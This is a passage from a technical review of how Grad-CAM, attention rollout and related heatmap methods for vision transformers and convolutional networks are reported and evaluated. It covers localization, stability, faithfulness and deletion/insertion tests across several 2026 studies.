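| Reshaping | How token values become an image | 14 × 14 grid, enlarged and rescaled to 0–1 |

They also ask authors to match their claims to the tensor they used for the map. For example, authors should not present a cross-attention map as a general map of what is important in the image. Authors can cite an earlier paper instead of giving the details only if that paper gives them in full.

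A complete description can be short. *Automated Identification of Accessory Mental Foramen Using Cone-Beam Computed Tomography*, a study of small extra openings in the jawbone, covers the equivalent points for two convolutional networks in a single paragraph. It specifies the layer and number of channels in each network, the use of the score before softmax, the averaging of gradients, the interpolation and the rescaling. It also specifies that the maps refer to the predicted class for general checks, and to the alternative class as well for examining errors.

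Reporting the full settings makes a heatmap reproducible, but it doesn't show how many other settings the authors tried first. Authors could reduce this problem by choosing the settings on separate images before making the figures, or by including maps from neighboring layers.

### Convolutional networks also leave a choice

Layer choice is also an issue outside transformers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, lists manual layer selection among the weaknesses of methods based on first gradients. One method in the review, SSG-CAM, instead searches automatically for the best combination of layers.

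*Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, a study of eye scans, shows how researchers make this choice in practice. Its authors found the maps from the earliest convolutional layers meaningless and those from the deepest too coarse, so they used the third layer. Where Grad-CAM gave no interpretable map, they switched to LayerCAM or a neighboring layer and noted this in the figure legend, so readers can identify the exceptions. Because they changed the settings until the maps were interpretable, the sensible appearance of the published maps is weak evidence about the model.

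Convolutional Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer by default, and its formula fixes how to average the gradients. The default layer can still be ambiguous. In Cai's tests on VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored far lower at the last convolution than on the feature map that enters the pooling layer. Vision transformers also require a choice of tensor and weighting.

### How far the audit's findings reach

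The 175 papers came from a single search query, so they are not a random sample of the literature. The filter also left out most medical journals, where heatmaps may influence how much clinicians trust a model. The figures for 2026 cover only part of the year. The percentages may be higher or lower outside this corpus.

Wall and colleagues also had to use judgment when coding the papers, because they often had to infer a method from figures, equations and citations. They assessed the published descriptions, but some authors may have released code that answers every open question. Heatmaps from some of the 101 papers that cited only convolutional methods may therefore be reproducible. Trying to regenerate the figures from released code would measure reproducibility more directly.

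Changing the settings drastically changed the heatmap for the terrier photograph, but one image cannot show how often this happens. Wall and colleagues did not measure faithfulness for any of the surveyed papers. They point out that a fully specified method can still give a poor explanation, and that a vaguely described one may produce plausible heatmaps.

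## Tests of localization, stability and faithfulness

Even a fully specified heatmap can misrepresent what the classifier used, so researchers check heatmaps with numerical tests. Three studies from 2026 tested Grad-CAM on vision transformers this way, with widely different results. Grad-CAM located objects almost as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, did no better than chance on a small transformer for inspecting silicon wafers, and ranked at or near the top on breast MRI scans. The tests measure different properties, and some of them are flawed.

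### Finding the object

*Does Explainability Transfer?* makes the broadest comparison in its main benchmark, which applies 13 explanation methods to the same eight networks as its Grad-CAM++ rerun. Each method explained the class the network predicted for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes the exact outline of each object. Two of the methods ran only on ViT-B/16 because they need a class token or standard softmax attention.

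The first test, the Pointing Game, uses only the brightest pixel of the heatmap. The score is the share of images in which that pixel lies inside the smallest upright rectangle around the object. These rectangles cover 59 percent of the image on average, so even a random point scored 0.61 in the benchmark.

The second test measures the share of the whole heatmap's "energy", the sum of its values, that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18, the average share of the image that the objects fill. The table includes VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies when noise is added to the image.

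| Network | Pointing Game, Grad-CAM | Pointing Game, Grad-CAM++ | Energy, Grad-CAM | Energy, Grad-CAM++ | Energy, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
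| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On both tests, Grad-CAM did nearly as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. Its three perfect scores in the Pointing Game are weaker evidence of localization than they seem, because the same maps put only 51 to 60 percent of their energy on the object. The random-point baseline is also easy to beat. Most of the rectangles are large and central, so a map that always peaked at the center of the image would hit many of them without using the network, but the benchmark doesn't include such a map.

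Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 is below chance on the first test but more than twice as good as chance on the second. A map with one very bright spot in a corner and a dimmer area over the object would produce this combination. Constant maps may also lower the result on the first test, because software often picks the first pixel, in the top left corner, when all values are equal. Grad-CAM++ produced 12 constant maps on ViT-B/16 in the 100-image rerun. Even if 12 percent of the images missed for this reason, the hit rate for the others would be only 0.56, still below chance.

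Grad-CAM did worst on the two EfficientViT networks. The team suggests that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which leaves the final feature map too even to show where the object is. In 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across positions as in Swin. Image-wide attention can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also have it and Grad-CAM did well on both. VarGrad, which works on pixels, put more than half of its energy on the object for both EfficientViT networks, so their output does depend on the object's pixels, though the final feature map may not show this well.

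A method's rank on one network only weakly predicted its rank on another. When the team ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network, the rank correlation averaged 0.35 across all pairs of networks (95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the test. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so small chance differences can reorder them.

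### Limits of the benchmark

The eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size. The team therefore draws conclusions only about which methods fail where, not about how large the difference is. The team also used a single random seed and one fixed layer per network, and averaged over all object classes, so a method that fails mainly on small objects, for example, would be hard to spot.

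It's also unclear how many images some of the scores are based on. According to the paper, every metric uses all 1,000 images. But the 33 Pointing Game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 all have an even second decimal, such as 0.84, 0.88 and 0.70. With 1,000 images, about half should be odd. With 50 images, each image would count for 0.02, so every score would be even. If Grad-CAM's 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 comes from 50 images, its standard error is about 0.06, and it isn't clearly better than a random point.

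### Stability, and attention rollout

The benchmark also measured stability with Max-Sensitivity, where lower values mean more stable heatmaps. Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 was seven times its average on ResNet-50, but this gap disappeared in the rerun with a different implementation (0.27 against 0.32). The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether plain Grad-CAM is less stable on a vision transformer.

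Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09. It uses no gradients. For each layer, it averages the attention tables of all heads into one table A and mixes this equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection. It then multiplies the mixed tables, layer after layer:

R(l) = ½ (A(l) + I) R(l−1), with R(0) = I

The class token's row of the final table is the heatmap. An example with two layers and two patches shows the effect of the multiplication. Suppose that in both layers the class token gives 60 percent of its attention to patch 1 and 40 percent to patch 2. In the first layer, patch 1 splits its attention equally between itself and patch 2, while patch 2 attends only to itself. After mixing, the class token's row in the second layer is 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for patch 1 and 0.2 for patch 2. Rollout then gives

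- patch 1: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.375
- patch 2: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.375

Rollout gives the two patches equal weight, although the class token attended more to patch 1 each time, because patch 1 already contained information from patch 2. It therefore accounts for some of the mixing between patches that Grad-CAM at a late layer misses. But it leaves out the MLPs and the values that attention carries, and it gives the same map for every class.

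Over 12 layers, repeated mixing can also make the rollout map nearly uniform. On ViT-B/16, rollout maps were among the least concentrated in the benchmark, and their Pointing Game score of 0.64 was close to that of a random point. High stability does not show that a map is useful as an explanation, because a map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable.

Convolutional networks can also produce such maps. Jia, Zhao and Li's *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examined Grad-CAM maps from classifiers of defect patterns on silicon wafers. For a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, the maps showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. A DenseNet-121 had one of the highest average stabilities in the study, 0.89 on a scale where 1 means no change, but its maps were no better than a random ordering at finding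 the pixels that mattered.

### Faithfulness correlation

Neither localization nor stability tests a heatmap against the network's use of the image. Faithfulness correlation tries to do this by changing random sets of pixels. For one image, the benchmark used this procedure:

1. Choose 224 of the 50,176 pixels at random and replace them.
2. Record how far the network's output falls.
3. Add up the heatmap's values at the same pixels.
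4. Repeat 20 times and calculate the correlation between the two quantities.

A faithful heatmap should have a high correlation, because replacing brighter pixels should lower the output more. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the average correlations were all close to zero, from −0.072 to 0.085. Grad-CAM scored 0.016 on ResNet-50 and −0.001 on ViT-B/16. A statistical test on the methods' ranks across the eight networks found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57).

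The settings explain much of this. Each run replaces less than half a percent of the image, so the output should barely change. The pixels are scattered across the image, so every random set has nearly the same total brightness in a smooth heatmap. With so little variation in either quantity, the correlation is mostly noise. For twenty unrelated pairs of numbers, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the results for single images varied by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.25.

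Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce that noise to about 0.007, but the reported averages vary much more. Fifty images would leave noise of about 0.03, which fits better and again suggests that some of the results came from a smaller sample. The team limits its conclusion to these settings and notes that it used 20 runs per image instead of the software's default of 100. The result therefore shows that the test is weak, but not that all the methods are equally faithful.

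A related measure, the faithfulness estimate, replaces pixels in order of importance, 448 at a time, and correlates their importance with the fall in the output. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout had the lowest score of all 13 methods, −0.120. The differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and the team regards them as inconclusive.

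### Deletion and insertion on silicon wafers

The masking tests in earlier sections are called deletion tests when they first remove the parts of the image where the heatmap is brightest, and insertion tests when they start with an empty image and restore those parts first. Here the score is the average height of the confidence curve, from 0 to 1, so a faithful heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

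Jia and colleagues used both tests on WM-811K, a collection of maps showing which chips on a wafer passed or failed. They trained four kinds of network from scratch on 64 by 64 pixel maps. They removed pixels by setting them to zero, the background value. The transformer with a class token, ViT-Tiny, divides each map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The table shows the results for one trained copy of each network on 198 maps.

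| Network and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Random order | Insertion (higher is better) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.480 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |

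In the deletion test, Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny did slightly worse than a random order, while rollout on the same network did far better. Jia and colleagues conclude that rollout's advantage comes from using the model's attention directly. They attribute about 42 percent of the gap between rollout and convolutional Grad-CAM to this direct access and 52 percent to combining all 12 layers.

The Grad-CAM score on ViT-Tiny may not measure Grad-CAM. The supplement gives the target layer as "the last Transformer encoder layer". If this means the output of that layer, the patch tokens have zero gradients and the map is blank for every wafer. The paper's one ViT-Tiny example shows a blank Grad-CAM map, which the caption describes as expected for a non-convolutional network. The team checked that gradients were not zero, but the layers it names for this check are all in the two convolutional networks.

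This evidence is indirect, because a map can also be blank when all its values are negative before the final ReLU, and the paper does not name the exact tensor. But zero gradients would explain the score well. All pixels in a blank map are tied, so the order of removal depends on how the software sorts equal values, and the score should be close to random. The 42 percent would then have no basis, since it comes from subtracting one score from the other. Repeating the test at the pre-attention tokens would settle the question.

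The convolutional networks don't have this problem, and Grad-CAM still did little or no better than chance on them. Low resolution is a likely reason. Swin-Tiny's last feature map has only 2 by 2 positions for such small inputs, and a standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 would shrink them to the same size. A map with four values, compared with rollout's 256, can rank the quadrants of a wafer but can't pick out a scratch.

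Comparison with RISE, which doesn't use the network's internals, shows how much Grad-CAM missed. RISE runs the network on randomly masked copies of the image, 4,000 in this study, and gives high values to pixels that tend to be visible when the network's confidence is high. Its deletion scores were between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, so all four relied on pixels that a heatmap could have identified.

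### Images the network has never seen

The tests above assume that confidence falls because evidence has been removed. But a network's training images contain no blacked-out regions, so the alteration itself also affects the output. A removal method can exaggerate a region's importance by replacing the region with content unlike the training images, or understate it by leaving some of the evidence visible.

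Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with blurred pixels instead of zeros. Rollout's score on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-18 rose from 0.486 to 0.559 and became the best of the four combinations. They suggest that blurring a compact group of failed chips leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognize. If so, the blurred test would penalize a heatmap for marking the defect precisely. They don't report a score for blurring pixels in random order, so we can't tell which of the four heatmaps still beat chance.

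The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of industrial products, and the networks had to separate defective items from good ones. With the DenseNet and RISE, the average confidence was 0.938 in the deletion test and 0.937 in the insertion test. The network's confidence stayed close to 1 at nearly every stage, whether the program was removing or restoring pixels, possibly because a black area on a product looks like a defect. If so, deleting pixels can't stop the network from predicting "defective", and the test can't distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones.

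Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Two painted the patches black or white, using values outside the range found in the test scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth was attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged and was used for the results given earlier. Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that weights the attention tables by gradients of the class score. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better.

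| Removal method | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.176. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the methods worked. The scores in the first row are all close to one third, the average of the three class probabilities whenever a network gives the same output for every image. The black patches may have caused such constant output after a few steps, regardless of the order in which patches were replaced.

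Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout remained the two best methods in all four rows, and Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM every time. The differences between the top two are smaller than their uncertainty. When Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking and counted only the first 30 percent of the removal steps, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead, with a score of 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better).

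Vision transformers allow patches to be removed more cleanly than convolutional networks do, because attention works with any number of tokens. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, left the removed patches out of the input and kept the correct position embeddings for the rest. This avoids filling the gaps with an arbitrary color, but the image is still incomplete, and the remaining patches receive the attention that the missing ones would have had. Another option is to retrain the network on images without the supposedly important pixels. Retraining makes damaged images familiar, but the test then applies to a new network, which may have learned to use other evidence.

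### Why good localization is not enough

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a human label, so they can't show whether the heatmap marks the regions the classifier used. Suppose a classifier tells two dog breeds apart by their ears. A heatmap that covers the whole dog evenly gets a hit in the Pointing Game and has all its energy inside the dog's outline, but it gives the legs as much credit as the ears, even though covering the legs would not change the prediction. If the classifier relied on the snow behind the dog instead, the same heatmap would get the same scores while missing everything the classifier used.

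The photographs of industrial products in MVTec AD provide a real case, because the dataset includes the exact outline of each defect. On ViT-Tiny, Jia and colleagues found that rollout's overlap score was about twice that of RISE (0.244 against 0.116). But RISE had the better deletion score (0.656 against 0.770, where lower is better). Rollout therefore agreed better with the human labels but, as far as the deletion test can measure, was worse at finding the pixels the network needed.

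The diffuse Grad-CAM maps of Poolpol and colleagues raise a similar problem. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, so a doctor judging the maps by eye might well have preferred a sharper but less faithful one.

Good localization is still some evidence of faithfulness. Mehri and colleagues compared many methods on three vision transformers and found that those with better deletion scores also tended to match the object outlines better. This is plausible for a well-trained ImageNet classifier, which usually has to use the object. The relation is least reliable when a classifier has learned a shortcut, such as a background or a marking on a medical scan, and finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons for drawing a heatmap.

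### When deletion and insertion disagree

Mehri and colleagues also found that methods that did well on one of the two removal tests tended to do worse on the other. An example shows that this can happen even with perfect knowledge of the network. Suppose patches A and B carry the same evidence, so the score rises by 6 whether one or both are present. Patch C adds another 4, so the full score is 10. The table gives the score after each of the three steps.

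| Order | Deletion steps | Sum (lower is better) | Insertion steps | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 10, 6, 0 | 16 | 6, 10, 10 | 26 |
| C, A, B | 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 4, 10, 10 | 24 |
| A, B, C | 10, 4, 0 | 14 | 6, 6, 10 | 22 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. A heatmap scores best on insertion if it ranks A first, because A is the most useful patch on its own. It scores best on deletion if it ranks C first, because removing A has no effect while B remains. A heatmap gives only one order, so none can be best on both tests for this network.

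Redundancy also makes insertion scores hard to interpret without a baseline. In Mehri and colleagues' tests, even inserting patches in random order scored well, because a vision transformer can recognize many objects from a random selection of patches. The same robustness made random order score badly on deletion. A high insertion score for Grad-CAM may therefore reflect the network's robustness more than the heatmap's quality.

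Some newer methods avoid gradients and search for the regions that produce the best curves. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a plausible heatmap is not sufficient evidence and that gradient methods don't directly measure how regions affect the output. Their search masks regions of the image, runs the network and keeps the combinations that preserve the prediction. Such methods should beat Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion tests, since they optimize nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. They also share the tests' weaknesses. If the network responds abnormally to masked images, the search will select regions that score well because of that response.

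### Comparing Grad-CAM with rollout

The studies don't agree on whether Grad-CAM or attention rollout is better for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM localized objects much better on ViT-B/16. Rollout had a large lead on wafers, but a blank map may explain it. The breast MRI study compares Grad-CAM directly with attention masking, and which is better depends on what Grad-CAM is expected to do.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
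|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over the classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |

Grad-CAM beat rollout when it explained a particular class but lost when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all classes. They suggest that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having information about the class rather than from tracing the computation better. But the averaged version also uses absolute gradients, so positive and negative effects in a channel no longer cancel, and that alone could have made the maps worse. The class-specific comparison is the relevant one for a user who wants to know why the model chose "malignant" over "benign".

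They add that their ranking agrees with a 2025 study by Barekatain and Glocker, who compared two explanation methods for vision transformers on two-dimensional medical images. The ranking may not hold elsewhere. Mehri and colleagues report that GenAtt, an attention-based method that had led earlier comparisons, fell behind Grad-CAM on EVA, a large transformer.

Another check, which requires no damaged images, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and redraws the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Poolpol and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues used such checks and found that some explanation methods were insensitive to the model's parameters or to its training labels. The check would be especially useful for patch-mean weighting, because patch tokens can retain the layout of the image even in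 an untrained network, and a weighted sum of them could still look like an outline of the object. None of the three 2026 studies included it.
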